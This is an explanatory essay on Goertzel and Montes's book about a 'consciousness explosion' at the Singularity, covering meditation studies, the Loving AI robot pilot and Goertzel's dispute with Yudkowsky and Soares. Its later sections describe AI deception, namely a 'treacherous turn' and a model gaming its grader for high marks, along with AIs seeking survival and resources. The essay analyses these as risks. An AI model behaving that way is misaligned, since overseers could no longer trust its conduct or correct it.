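# Goertzel and Montes's "Consciousness Explosion" Thesis about the Singularity

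## The book, its authors and its reception

*The Consciousness Explosion* (2024) is a book by the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Ben Goertzel and the neuroscientist Gabriel Axel Montes about the future of AI and human experience. Goertzel and Montes argue that superintelligent machines will soon advance so fast that ordinary humans can no longer work at the forefront of science and engineering. They expect this event, the technological Singularity, to also transform conscious experience, which they call an "experiential Singularity". They argue that to prosper through it, people will have to develop their compassion, ethics and consciousness rapidly, along with their technology.

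Some of this vocabulary comes from AI research. *Narrow AI* is limited to specific tasks, like a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has roughly human breadth of ability and can learn and reason across unfamiliar tasks. In the Digital Disruption podcast interview *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel informally defined AGI as AI that makes leaps beyond what it was taught about as well as people do. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. Speaking to the podcaster Stephan Spencer, Goertzel described narrow AI, AGI and ASI as successive stages.

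Goertzel thinks it hardly needs arguing that ASI could be much more intelligent than humans. He gave two reasons in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira more than a year after the book came out. First, physics allows a given amount of matter to store and process many orders of magnitude more information than a brain does. Second, evolution produces what works, which need not be the best that is physically possible. The cheetah is very fast, for example, but nobody supposes it is the fastest runner the laws of physics permit. This is a good argument that smarter systems are possible, but it has no bearing on how soon anyone will build one.

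The *technological Singularity* is the predicted point at which superintelligent machines advance so fast that unaided humans no longer lead progress. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word in this sense in 1983. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which machines that can do AI research as well as people design better machines, which then design better ones still. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion", and the book's title presumably plays on his phrase. Some writers use "Singularity" loosely for any runaway technological change, and others use it strictly for a moment when speed and intelligence become infinite. Goertzel and Montes use a definition between these two, in which humans stop leading progress but their fate is left open. They think that humans may still flourish "in their own ways" if all goes well.

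### Kurzweil's dates and Feinberg's question

The thesis combines a forecast by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who now works at Google, with a much older question about purpose. Penguin, one of his publishers, traces his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Goertzel told Shapira that Kurzweil projected the growth of computing power, found that by 2029 a machine on a desk or in a server rack would have roughly the capability of a human brain, and then assumed that the software would catch up.

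The second step is much weaker than the first, and Goertzel ran into the difficulty early. As a teenager, he tried to write AI programs on an Atari 400 with 16 kilobytes of memory and learned that people do not solve problems the way they think they do. Even so, he told Shapira that events have roughly followed Kurzweil's path, although nobody foresaw the order in which AI has acquired its abilities.

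Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045, which Goertzel describes as the point when a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species. Kurzweil himself gives people a larger part. He expects superhuman AI to help engineers connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so that humanity and its technology merge. Goertzel accepted 2029 as the date for AGI but told Kurzweil that sixteen more years was too long a gap before the Singularity. An AGI could rewrite its own source code and build itself new hardware, so progress should speed up once one exists.

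That disagreement matters for the book's thesis. Under Kurzweil's timetable, people would have most of a generation between the first AGI and the Singularity, and would enter the Singularity merged with machines. If Goertzel is right that the gap will be shorter, people will have to develop the compassion and ethics they need sooner, perhaps largely before AGI arrives.

The question about purpose comes from *The Prometheus Project* (1968), by the physicist Gerald Feinberg. Goertzel told Shapira that he found the book in a used bookstore around 1973 or 1974, when he was six or seven. Feinberg expected that within a few decades there would be machines smarter than people, tiny machines able to build whatever anyone wanted, and a cure for aging. Humanity would then have to choose what to use them for. Goertzel remembers the choice as "wild consciousness expansion or pointless rampant consumerism".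 Feinberg also asked how humanity should decide, and proposed that the United Nations place computers around the world so that people could vote.

Goertzel worded the question from memory about fifty years later, and his memory is not perfect (he calls Feinberg a Princeton professor, but Feinberg taught at Columbia). His account is still useful evidence of what drew him to the subject, and it helps show where he and Montes go beyond Feinberg. In the question as he recalls it, consciousness expansion is one possible use of great technological power, and a consumerist future would waste that power. Goertzel and Montes hold that people need inner development to benefit from the Singularity at all. This stronger claim needs a different kind of support, because a preference for expanded consciousness over consumerism would not establish it.

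### The authors

Goertzel, born in 1966, has worked on AGI for most of his career. According to the biography in Skeptic's September 2024 interview episode *The Road to Singularity*, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989 and taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before moving into software. In 2005 he published the book *Artificial General Intelligence*. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, so the author biography at the bookseller AbeBooks goes too far in crediting Goertzel with introducing the AGI concept in that book, but he did much to popularize it. He leads the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, and SingularityNET, a decentralized AI organization.

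Goertzel's views on humanity's future took shape in the late 1990s on the Extropy email list, then a meeting place for people interested in radical life extension, mind uploading and thinking machines. He told Shapira that one group there expected humans, with some upgrades, to stay in charge, while a minority of perhaps a tenth thought it obvious that machines could far surpass human intelligence. That minority included Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known pessimist about AI. The book's definition of the Singularity, in which "traditional humans" are no longer at the forefront, fits the minority view.

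Goertzel has also written on parapsychology, and he and Damien Broderick edited *Evidence for Psi*, a collection of research reports on the paranormal. He sees less of a boundary between this interest and his work in computer science than most AI researchers would.

Montes has a lower public profile than Goertzel. AbeBooks describes him as a neuroscientist, musician and inventor who both studies and practices "consciousness development", with a focus on AI. The two had already written about the book's subject in a chapter titled *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, with Montes as first author. There they asked what counts as a mind, given that humanity and its AI systems might together come to form a "global brain". A *mindplex* is a group of minds more unified than a society and less unified than a single mind. They drew on two schools in the philosophy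 of mind, one that treats a mind as building inner representations of the world and another, enactivism, that locates it in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Given this earlier work, Montes probably contributed more to the book than its spiritual themes.

### Publication

The e-book is dated 12 June 2024, while the German bookseller Schweitzer Online gives 14 May for the paperback, a large-format volume of 784 pages. Goertzel and Montes address "curious and open-minded readers" and offer tools for coping with the changes they describe, so the book is partly a self-help guide. Daria Oss illustrated it, and it is labelled a comic book in the file name of one edition. Because Goertzel and Montes also give the book away as a PDF on its website, sales would be a poor measure of its readership.

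A sentence from the book, quoted by a reader on Goodreads, bears on Feinberg's second question, about who should decide. According to this sentence, the "mass mind of humanity" understands itself, the world and AGI too poorly to allocate resources in a certain way. If that is the authors' settled view, a worldwide vote like the one Feinberg wanted would not help much until the voters had changed. That reading fits the thesis closely, but one sentence is weak evidence for the position of a 784-page book.

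The publisher, Humanity+ Press, is the imprint of Humanity+, a futurist nonprofit that Goertzel chaired when the book came out. The press had already published at least five of his books. The foreword is credited to Sophia the Robot, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Goertzel was chief scientist there and, according to Skeptic, led the team that wrote Sophia's software. As of 2018 that software combined scripted lines, a chat system and OpenCog, Goertzel's AI framework at the time. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the robot "Wizard-of-Oz AI". The foreword is probably best read as a playful touch that suits an illustrated book. Neither the imprint nor the foreword is an outside endorsement, because Goertzel had a leading role in both organizations.

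### Reception

No newspaper, trade magazine or academic journal seems to have reviewed *The Consciousness Explosion*, and few scholars appear to have cited it. In January 2026 Goodreads' *The Consciousness Explosion Quotes* page showed two written reviews and six ratings, which averaged 4.17 out of 5. With so few ratings, changing one from five stars to one would lower the average to 3.5. Open Library, a catalogue edited by volunteers, had no reader reviews of the book. This lack of reviews is not evidence that the book is good or bad, since it may just be hard to find.

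Kurzweil's 448-page sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared in the same month as Goertzel and Montes's book, from Viking, a large commercial publisher. Publishers Weekly called it a "fanciful prognosis" and discussed Kurzweil's suggestion that a person's memories and personality might one day move to a digital medium, which raises the question of whether the copy would be the same person. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also reviewed the book and explained Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier. So reviewers in 2024 were willing to read about the Singularity and consciousness. Goertzel and Montes lacked Kurzweil's fame and a publisher with Viking's reach, which probably accounts for much of the difference in reception.

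The book did bring Goertzel invitations to talk. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, interviewed him in *The Road to Singularity* (2024), an episode of The Michael Shermer Show that runs almost two and a half hours and was released on 1 September. They covered the alignment problem (how to make an AI's goals match human values), which values those should be, universal basic income, and whether AGI could solve political and economic problems. A good part of the conversation was about machine consciousness, including the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience, the philosophers' "zombies" that behave like people but feel nothing, and how anyone would know whether an AI was sentient. Of the seventeen topics in the program notes, only altered states and mind uploading clearly concern what might happen to *human* experience, which is the book's distinctive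 subject.

On 22 January 2026, Jim Rutt and Goertzel discussed the consciousness explosion as something that happens alongside the development of AI, in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 330 Worldviews*. They also talked about Goertzel's panpsychism (the view that some form of experience is a basic and universal feature of reality) and the researcher Jeffery Martin's work on "fundamental well-being", a lasting contentment with less self-directed thought. Other topics included psychedelics, remote viewing, apparent cases of reincarnation, and how long human existence would remain interesting after a Singularity, which was a harder question for the optimistic picture. Rutt's episode listing shows that he had hosted Nate Soares three months earlier. Soares argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so Rutt's audience had recently heard the opposite case.

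Goertzel had been on Rutt's program at least three times before, and the 2026 episode was part of a series about guests' worldviews, so the invitation is weak evidence that the book itself was attracting attention. Both hosts interviewed Goertzel without Montes, and there has been hardly any public discussion of Montes's contribution to the argument.

People have argued far more about Goertzel's general optimism than about the book. His *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) answered the case that Yudkowsky and Soares had made for expecting human extinction. John Clark, who knew Goertzel and Yudkowsky from a mailing list in the 1990s, wrote to two online discussion groups that he agreed with nearly all of Goertzel's essay (*Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, 2025). His agreement with the essay is not evidence that he accepts the book's thesis about compassion and consciousness.

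*Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (Salmon, 2026) reports an exchange between Goertzel and the technologist Jaron Lanier over how far empathy should extend to AI systems. Lanier argued that legal and social systems require a clear line of responsibility. He was disputing Goertzel's position on autonomous AI rather than the book, but a reader of the book could fairly ask whether the greater compassion Goertzel and Montes call for should extend to machines, and who would answer for a machine's conduct if it did.

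## What the "experiential Singularity" means

Goertzel and Montes make two claims when they call the Singularity experiential. They predict that superintelligence will transform conscious experience, and they say people "will need" to grow in compassion, ethics and consciousness if humanity is to prosper.

A pessimist could accept this condition and still expect disaster, believing that people will not change in time. Meeting the condition would not guarantee success, since even a very compassionate humanity could make a fatal engineering mistake.

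The forecast and the condition are also independent. Brain implants and new drugs might transform experience but leave people as selfish as before. Or people might stay much as they are and prosper anyway, because engineers made the machines safe or governments regulated them well. The condition is much harder to establish than the forecast because Goertzel and Montes have to rule out this second possibility.

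On the Mindplex Podcast, after the book came out, Goertzel gave the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram one reason for the condition. He would like more of the people who build AI to be in a "compassionate and blissful state", so that they do not develop it only to make a company richer or a country more powerful. Builders' motives probably affect what they build, but this argument concerns a fairly small number of developers and executives, while the book's condition applies to humanity. Changing the wider public in time would be difficult. Goertzel expected human-level AGI within three to ten years, and pointed out that yoga took about sixty years to win acceptance from Western doctors.

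### Three senses of "consciousness"

In the most basic sense, a being is conscious if it has any experience at all. A mouse that feels pain is conscious in this sense, and most people assume that a thermostat is not. People also speak of states of consciousness, such as dreaming, drunkenness or deep meditation. A "higher level" of consciousness can also mean moral maturity, where someone considers more than their own interests and acts well toward others.

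Wakefulness, meditative calm and kindness can vary separately. A cruel person is no less awake than a kind one, and someone can reach a deep calm in meditation and then treat their family badly. Buddhist tradition makes a similar distinction between training in ethics, concentration and wisdom, which Ingram described to Goertzel. Ingram thought the world could get a lot of the benefit from basic ethics before anyone tried more advanced meditation.

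The book's condition requires moral maturity. Meditation research mostly measures mental states, and panpsychism is a view about which things have experience at all. Neither is relevant to the condition without a further argument.

### Routes to expanded experience

Meditation and psychedelic drugs are the familiar routes. People have used both for thousands of years without AI, so these practices alone cannot explain why a *technological* Singularity should be experiential. The other routes need technology that nobody has built yet.

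Engineers might build minds quite unlike human ones. On The Jim Rutt Show in January 2026, Goertzel compared minds to computer programs, which can run a single sequence of steps, called a thread, or many threads at once. Human consciousness is single-threaded, in that a person follows one train of thought at a time, and short-term memory holds only seven items, plus or minus two. An ASI could be multi-threaded, with perhaps thousands of trains of thought running at once.

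Many threads would clearly let a system do more, but it is less clear that they would give it a larger experience. A call centre with a thousand operators holds a thousand conversations at once, but presumably nobody experiences all of them. A multi-threaded mind would need something to join its threads into a single point of view, and more speed and memory would not obviously provide that.

Goertzel also thinks machines could skip the work that people put into meditation. He told Ingram that people have to calm their breath and empty their minds because of the way human bodies and attention evolved. An engineer could instead design an AGI to be blissful, compassionate and aware of its connection to the world from the start. Ingram wondered whether a machine would feel pleasure or pain at all, and what an "oceanic" state could be for something that may not model space as people do. Goertzel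 granted that people might understand such a mind only as well as they understand an octopus. He suggested that a brain-computer interface might let them share some of its experience, though they could find it hard to bring that experience back into ordinary human thinking.

Uploading would copy the structure of a person's brain into a computer, which would then run it as a program. Goertzel and Rutt discussed uploading and staying in human form as two options for people after a good Singularity. An uploaded person could in principle add memory or threads, so uploading might give humans access to whatever experiences the new machine minds have.

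The last route is to join minds. Goertzel introduced the word "mindplex" in about 2003, as he recalled in the online magazine Mindplex. In a healthy human mind the whole person dominates the parts, and in a society the individual members do most of the thinking. In a mindplex neither level dominates. Montes and Goertzel proposed in 2020 that a mindplex of humans and AI systems could have several "theatres of consciousness" at once, one for each member and one for the group. They expected reports from people in unusual states of consciousness to help designers build one. A meditator's sense of merging with everything shows what a human brain can feel, but it is much weaker evidence that two brains could share a feeling.

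### Martin's studies of fundamental well-being

Human practice is the only one of these routes that researchers can already study, and Goertzel has taken a close interest in Jeffery Martin's work on it. The University of Arizona's *TSC Speaker 2026* describes Martin as a social scientist, entrepreneur and president of the California Institute for Human Science. Two of Goertzel's adult children, a cousin and several of his staff have taken Martin's training, but Goertzel has not. He and Martin are also working on language models that could bring Martin's course to many more people, which would help with the speed problem if the course works.

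In his academic work, Martin calls fundamental well-being "persistent non-symbolic experience". *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (Martin, 2020) reports on interviews with 319 adults who said they had lived in some form of it for at least a year. Martin found the first participants through books and public documents, then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Most interviews lasted six to twelve hours. The participants' average age was about 54, about 78 percent of those who gave their sex were men, and 72 percent lived in the United States.

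Everyone described a deep sense that life was fundamentally okay. Martin asked participants how much their thoughts about themselves had decreased, and nearly all the answers fell between 80 and 95 percent. He arranged the accounts along a continuum of "locations", of which the first four covered about 95 percent of participants:

- At Location 1, people still had positive and negative emotions, but the negative ones passed quickly.
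- At Location 2, they no longer felt that there was a separate self doing the seeing and hearing.
- At Location 3, they felt one constant emotion, a mixture of compassion, joy and love.
- At Location 4, they reported no emotion and no sense of making decisions.

People who had moved to Location 4 from an earlier one said their well-being had increased. But the feeling of compassion is strongest at Location 3 and disappears at Location 4, which complicates using the continuum as a path to compassion.

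Martin also saw little change in how participants behaved. They generally kept their politics, hobbies and mannerisms, and their colleagues and families rarely noticed anything. Those who had not been environmentalists usually did not become so. Participants were often dogmatic about the experience, and those who had known only one location had trouble accepting that people who described the experience differently had really had it.

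One participant was a retired doctor in his sixties who lost his father and sister in quick succession. Over dinner he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful, while at the bar his girlfriend told Martin's colleague that the doctor was sleeping badly, had little appetite and was unusually tense. Martin found the same mismatch in two other participants under stress. If a doctor can miss the signs of stress in himself, a person who reports becoming more compassionate could also be wrong, so it would be worth asking the people around them.

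These interviews could not show what caused the state, because Martin met the participants after it had begun. In his later courses, he could compare people before and after. *How to Safely, Reliably, and Rapidly Reach Fundamental Wellbeing* (Martin, 2020) gives results for the Finders Course, a four-month program of meditation and positive psychology. About 70 percent of the roughly 1,500 people who completed it reported reaching fundamental well-being. Among all who completed it, depression scores fell 47 percent and perceived stress fell 34 percent. About 20 percent of participants dropped out, so if none of them reached the state, the success rate among people who started was nearer 56 percent. In 2020 Martin tried a six-week version, and about 64 percent of the roughly 260 seekers who completed it reported success.

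Depression fell by 60 percent among people who reported fundamental well-being and by 25 percent among those who did not. Martin treats this gap as a sign of how much the state itself adds. But participants sorted themselves into these groups at the end of the course, and people whose depression had lifted would be more inclined to report fundamental well-being. On the item closest to moral maturity, which was also self-reported, 85 percent of the first group said they had become more tolerant of others, compared with 64 percent of the second.

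In Clearer Thinking's *Experiments for enlightenment and fundamental wellbeing* (2023), the host Spencer Greenberg asked Martin where his success rate of about 65 percent came from. Martin said that participants assess themselves, with guidance his team has refined over many years. He added that, once they had this guidance, about half the people who joined the six-week course as seekers turned out to have fundamental well-being already. Martin rightly leaves them out of the success rate, but they had enrolled because they thought they lacked fundamental well-being. If a week of instruction can persuade half of the entrants that they already had it, then some of the later "transitions" may also be changes in how people describe themselves.

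Greenberg said he would love to see a randomized trial in which half the participants used something like a meditation app and the researchers did not know who was in which group. Martin replied that a control group "doesn't matter" here, because no other six-week course seems to produce results like his. This is a poor reason, since other courses do not give people his guidance and then ask them his questions. He had a better reason for the early years, when the program took four months and hours of work a day, and few people would have agreed to wait that long or do a dummy version. A six-week course is much easier to test. Researchers have run randomized controlled trials of brief meditation online, including the two in *The effect of a short mindfulness meditation practice on positive mental health*.

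Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. People often sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. Those who finish months of daily practice also strongly want to believe it worked. Ingram, an early interviewee of Martin's, told Goertzel he had heard that a number of people who had taken the courses doubted the success rates, and that some had spoken of subtle encouragement to claim higher attainments than they could sustain. Goertzel defended Martin's effort to collect data, which he thought far greater than in traditional meditation communities, but conceded that much of the data comes from a "self selected subset" of participants.

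### The Loving AI pilot

Goertzel has also tested whether a machine can help people reach such states. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot study in Hong Kong in which the robot Sophia led ten people through conversation, relaxation and meditation while its software imitated their facial expressions. Each participant put on a heart monitor, filled in questionnaires about love, mood and resilience, spent ten to fifteen minutes in a private room with the robot and a videographer, and then answered the same questions again.

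On average, participants reported more love, especially toward robots, and a more pleasant mood, and their heart rates fell. Their reported arousal (how stirred up they felt) did not change. The team found this reassuring, because people who were just trying to please the researchers might have reported improvement on every measure. But it is only slightly reassuring, since anyone meditating with a "loving" robot can guess that the researchers hope for love and calm, and would have no reason to report feeling more stirred up.

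The pilot had no matched controls, and most people's hearts slow down when they sit quietly for 15 minutes. The team also added blink mirroring the night before the last three sessions, so the participants did not all get the same treatment. Goertzel and colleagues called their results "preliminary and inconclusive", but in the same report they described the pilot as "an exciting success".

In the most striking session, Sophia malfunctioned and stopped giving instructions for about eight minutes. The robot sat with its eyes closed, mirroring a man who was meditating. He later described the experience as transcendent. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that it would have been less profound if the robot had worked properly. If he was right, the robot helped most while doing almost nothing, and a comparison with a silent human companion or an empty chair would have been very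 informative.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (2020) cites a 2018 workshop poster by the same group on robots and self-transcendent states, so the work did continue. But greater love for a robot is not obviously moral progress. Goertzel objects to AI products that make money for their owners by persuading people to do things that are bad for them, and people who love a robot are probably easier to persuade.

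### Does more intelligence bring more consciousness?

The forecast covers machines as well as human practice, but a far more intelligent machine might not be a more conscious one. It might do everything a brilliant scientist can do and feel nothing. The hard problem of consciousness makes this difficult to rule out, because an explanation of how a system perceives, remembers and plans seems to leave open whether it feels anything. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, devotes a chapter to ten features that might be essential to consciousness, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence would need to have whichever features are essential.

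Panpsychists reply that the hard problem rests on a false assumption, that matter has no experience until something adds it. The philosopher Philip Goff, the guest in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Philip Goff*, is a panpsychist like Goertzel, who told Ingram that he thinks even an electrical adapter has some consciousness. For him, then, a brilliant system with no experience at all is impossible. (He has also used panpsychism to interpret psychic phenomena as "nonlocal consciousness", but his claims about AI do not depend on this.)

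This reply helps less than it seems to, because if an adapter has experience, then having experience does not set a superintelligence apart from it. The important question is whether the tiny experiences of a system's parts combine into one rich experience of the whole, and panpsychists do not agree on how that happens. A superintelligence might resemble the call centre, with a lot of activity but no single subject that experiences all of it.

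Goertzel suspects that chatbots have some form of consciousness, located in the activity of their neural networks. But he thinks that when people ask them about it, they only predict what a person would say. If he is right, people can learn almost nothing about a chatbot's experience by talking to it. He expects AGI to need the ability to examine its own workings, which would make its reports about its experience better evidence, though people would still have to decide whether to believe them.

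The opposite can also happen, as when a meditator's experience changes a lot but their intelligence hardly changes. Some of Martin's participants, including a doctoral student and a senior executive, did well in demanding work even though they felt they had no ability to make decisions. Participants said they thought more clearly, but from Location 2 onward they also became worse at remembering appointments. By analogy, two equally intelligent AIs might have very different experiences.

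Suppose a computer runs an uploaded person a thousand times faster than a brain. The copy could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, which would make it much more capable in practice. If it is conscious, it also has far more experience in each hour, but of the same kind, so a resentful person would still be resentful. If it is not conscious, it would still insist that it was, because it reproduces everything the original would have said. Its abilities would be the same in either case, so testing them could not show whether it is conscious.

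Universal experience would not have to be kind, either. On The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel said he feels intuitively that there is joy and compassion in consciousness itself and in the "basic ground of being". Even if he is right, torturers and guided missiles would share that ground, so it cannot be enough to make a mind good. Panpsychism would also apply equally to the blissful AGI Goertzel wants to build and to the AI systems he criticizes. He complained to Ingram that AI developers think about business, military or espionage goals, and that whatever state of consciousness their systems have arises as a side effect.

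## Why Goertzel thinks AGI can be made beneficial

Shared experience may not be enough to make a mind good. Goertzel expects an AGI's goodness to come from the way people design and raise it. *Beneficial AGI* is AGI whose goals and conduct serve humans and other sentient beings. Goertzel and Montes write that people may flourish alongside superintelligence "if all goes well", and Goertzel has since explained why he thinks it can, in his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares and his May 2026 debate with Shapira. Montes took no part in either.

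Goertzel's argument has five main premises:

- Intelligence is open-ended growth, not just the pursuit of a fixed goal.
- In practice, a mind's values and its intelligence develop together.
- People will build AGI out of human culture. They will not pick it at random from all possible minds.
- An AGI with a compassionate design and a good upbringing will probably be compassionate, and will stay so as it rewrites itself.
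- Minds that cooperate solve more problems than minds that fight.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predict in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, quotes this thesis.

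Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow today's AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system scores well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. Evolution selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to similarly end up with goals that merely accompanied high scores in training. They think a superintelligence would use the Earth's matter and energy for those goals, and people would not survive.

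Goertzel wrote that they treat beneficial AGI as "impossible", but a reader commenting on his essay pointed out that their claim is narrower, limited to "current techniques" and present understanding. The limit matters for Goertzel's plans because he does not expect larger language models alone to become AGI. His framework, Hyperon, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning and evolutionary learning, so it might fall outside "current techniques". It is harder to see how Hyperon falls outside present understanding, since Goertzel admits that he cannot prove an early AGI would keep its goals.

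Goertzel has complained since 2010 that Yudkowsky's side goes from saying AGI might kill everyone to saying it almost certainly will. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains less evidence than its title would lead one to expect. They are hardly neutral, since they were answering critics who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but their objection has some force because much of the book's case rests on analogies. Even so, the weakness of an argument for doom doesn't show that AGI will be safe, and Goertzel's case still depends on his own premises being true.

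### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky's basic mistake is to treat intelligence as pure optimization, in which a system gets better and better at achieving a goal. He prefers the concept of *open-ended intelligence*, which he says he explored in the 2024 book. It comes from his friend David Weinbaum, who wrote a doctoral thesis on it at the Free University of Brussels. Weinbaum describes an intelligent system as one that organizes itself and has two drives. *Individuation* is the drive to go on existing as the same system, and *self-transcendence* is the drive to grow beyond its present form. Goertzel thinks a mind like this is unlikely to understand the universe deeply and yet pursue one psychopathic goal.

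*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives Goertzel some support. It argues that having many values, which different situations bring out, helps a mind cope with an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would not replace them with a single goal. But those values might not include human welfare.

Shapira objected that AI will rapidly get better at achieving its goals, however one defines intelligence. People and AIs live on the same "game board", so one side's success can be the other's loss. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe, although he accepted the forecast about AI's growing abilities. He compared the AI's power to his own ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at tag, which does not define his life. But this comparison undermines his argument, because his daughter is safe with him because he loves her. A strong adult who didn't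 care about her could be dangerous even if he had no interest in tag.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument that AIs with very different final goals would still tend to seek survival and resources, because both are useful for almost any goal. In *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay about Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel compared this to a dog assuming that all future super-dogs will live for sex, meat and running around in fields. He also argued that an AI willing to create any successor it can think of should beat a rival that only creates successors with its own identity and goals, because the first AI has more designs to choose from. If so, self-preservation may not be such a universal aim. But in such a contest, an AI would also gain by dropping its compassion whenever a ruthless successor would be stronger. Goertzel's optimism therefore depends on superintelligences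 not competing in this way, and he doubts that they will.

### Possible, common or likely to be built

The *orthogonality thesis*, as Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel told Shapira that this was "a very dishonest and misleading idea". Shapira then separated three claims:

- **Bad goals are possible.** At least one possible AI is extremely intelligent and has terrible values. Goertzel said this is probably true.
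- **Bad goals are common.** A large share of possible superintelligent AIs have terrible values. Goertzel was less sure.
- **People will build an AI with bad goals.** Goertzel said this is the claim to care about, and he thinks people can avoid it.

Bostrom's thesis is only a claim about what is possible, and Goertzel accepts that claim, so calling the thesis "dishonest" is unfair. Goertzel's real complaint is that it is irrelevant. In 2015 he noted that thermodynamics allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but that nobody worries about this. Possibility is enough, however, to refute the view that a clever enough machine must be kind.

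Yudkowsky has argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel largely agrees, but replies that people will build "mind children" rather than pick minds at random, and that these will start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He told Shapira that worrying about random minds is like arguing that a random child won't love him, when he raised his own children in a specific way.

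This answers the argument about random minds well but is weaker against the 2025 book's argument, which is about training. A system can learn from human writing and still get its motives from a training process that nobody understands well.

Goertzel would like to believe that intelligence corrects bad values, so that even an AGI that started out "kind of nasty" would become compassionate. He has tried to convince himself of this and failed. This is a large concession, because an AGI with bad values might then keep them no matter how intelligent it became.

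### Mammals and children

Goertzel cites animals as part of his evidence that values and intelligence go together. In his 2025 essay, he observed that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups. The need to care for helpless offspring, rather than intelligence, could explain much of their compassion.

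There are exceptions in both directions. Crocodile mothers guard their nests and carry their hatchlings to the water. Octopuses are clever but live mostly alone and sometimes eat one another. Chimpanzees are among the cleverest mammals, but groups of them sometimes kill chimpanzees from neighbouring groups. Since an AGI would have no ancestors that nursed their young, it might become intelligent without developing any warmth. The animal evidence fits better with Goertzel's view that upbringing matters.

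Goertzel, who has five children, told Shapira that raising a child to be warm and compassionate is "not that hard", though there is no guarantee. Shapira replied that it is difficult to tell how much of the compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is built in and said AGI would likewise need both the built-in capacity and the upbringing. Its designers would put motivation at its core, equip it to understand itself and others, and make compassion one of its top-level goals. People would then raise it by working with it on beneficial projects.

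He had put this idea more formally in 2016, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. His Value Learning Thesis holds that an AGI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it interactively while its intelligence rises toward the human level. His Value Evolution Thesis holds that repeated self-modification will leave such an AGI with roughly the same values as a population of humans who keep increasing their own intelligence. If the second thesis is true, the future the AGI creates will be only as good as the one those enhanced humans would create. That would be one reason to want people to become more compassionate, as Goertzel and Montes do.

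Parents have two large advantages over AGI developers. Evolution has already prepared a child's brain for affection, and parents remain stronger than their child for many years, whereas Goertzel expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months.

A young AI might also behave well only while it is weak, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". In 2015 Goertzel could not rule this out but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested experiments on less intelligent AIs to find out when it happens. Such experiments would be useful, but methods that detect deception in these AIs might fail on more intelligent ones.

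### The evidence from language models

Goertzel wrote in the 2025 essay that developers can meaningfully influence language models through training, which "hints that value learning is tractable". Training certainly affects what the models do, but it is less clear whether it teaches them values, because good behavior during training could come from caring about people or only about the score.

Suppose a grader gives a model high marks for honest answers. A model whose goal is honesty and a model whose only goal is high marks would mostly give the same answers. They would differ only where the grader could be fooled, for example by a confident answer it could not check. A developer who saw only the marks could not tell which model the training had produced.

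*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a different difficulty. A language model's answers can imply inconsistent values, because it learns from texts that express many different values and adapts to each prompt. It may give a compassionate answer in one conversation without having compassion as a lasting goal.

Goertzel could reply that he wants to build an AGI that isn't a language model and has motives of its own. He criticizes systems that only pursue narrow rewards, which would include a model that cared only about scoring well. But if his AGI will be so different from language models, their successes are also poor evidence that it will learn good values.

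### Cooperation among unequal minds

Goertzel told Shapira that there is a strong mathematical and computational argument that cooperation is more efficient than conflict. Agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that hide things from one another. Superintelligences on a network could exchange parts of their minds, so he expects them to form a well-coordinated mindplex.

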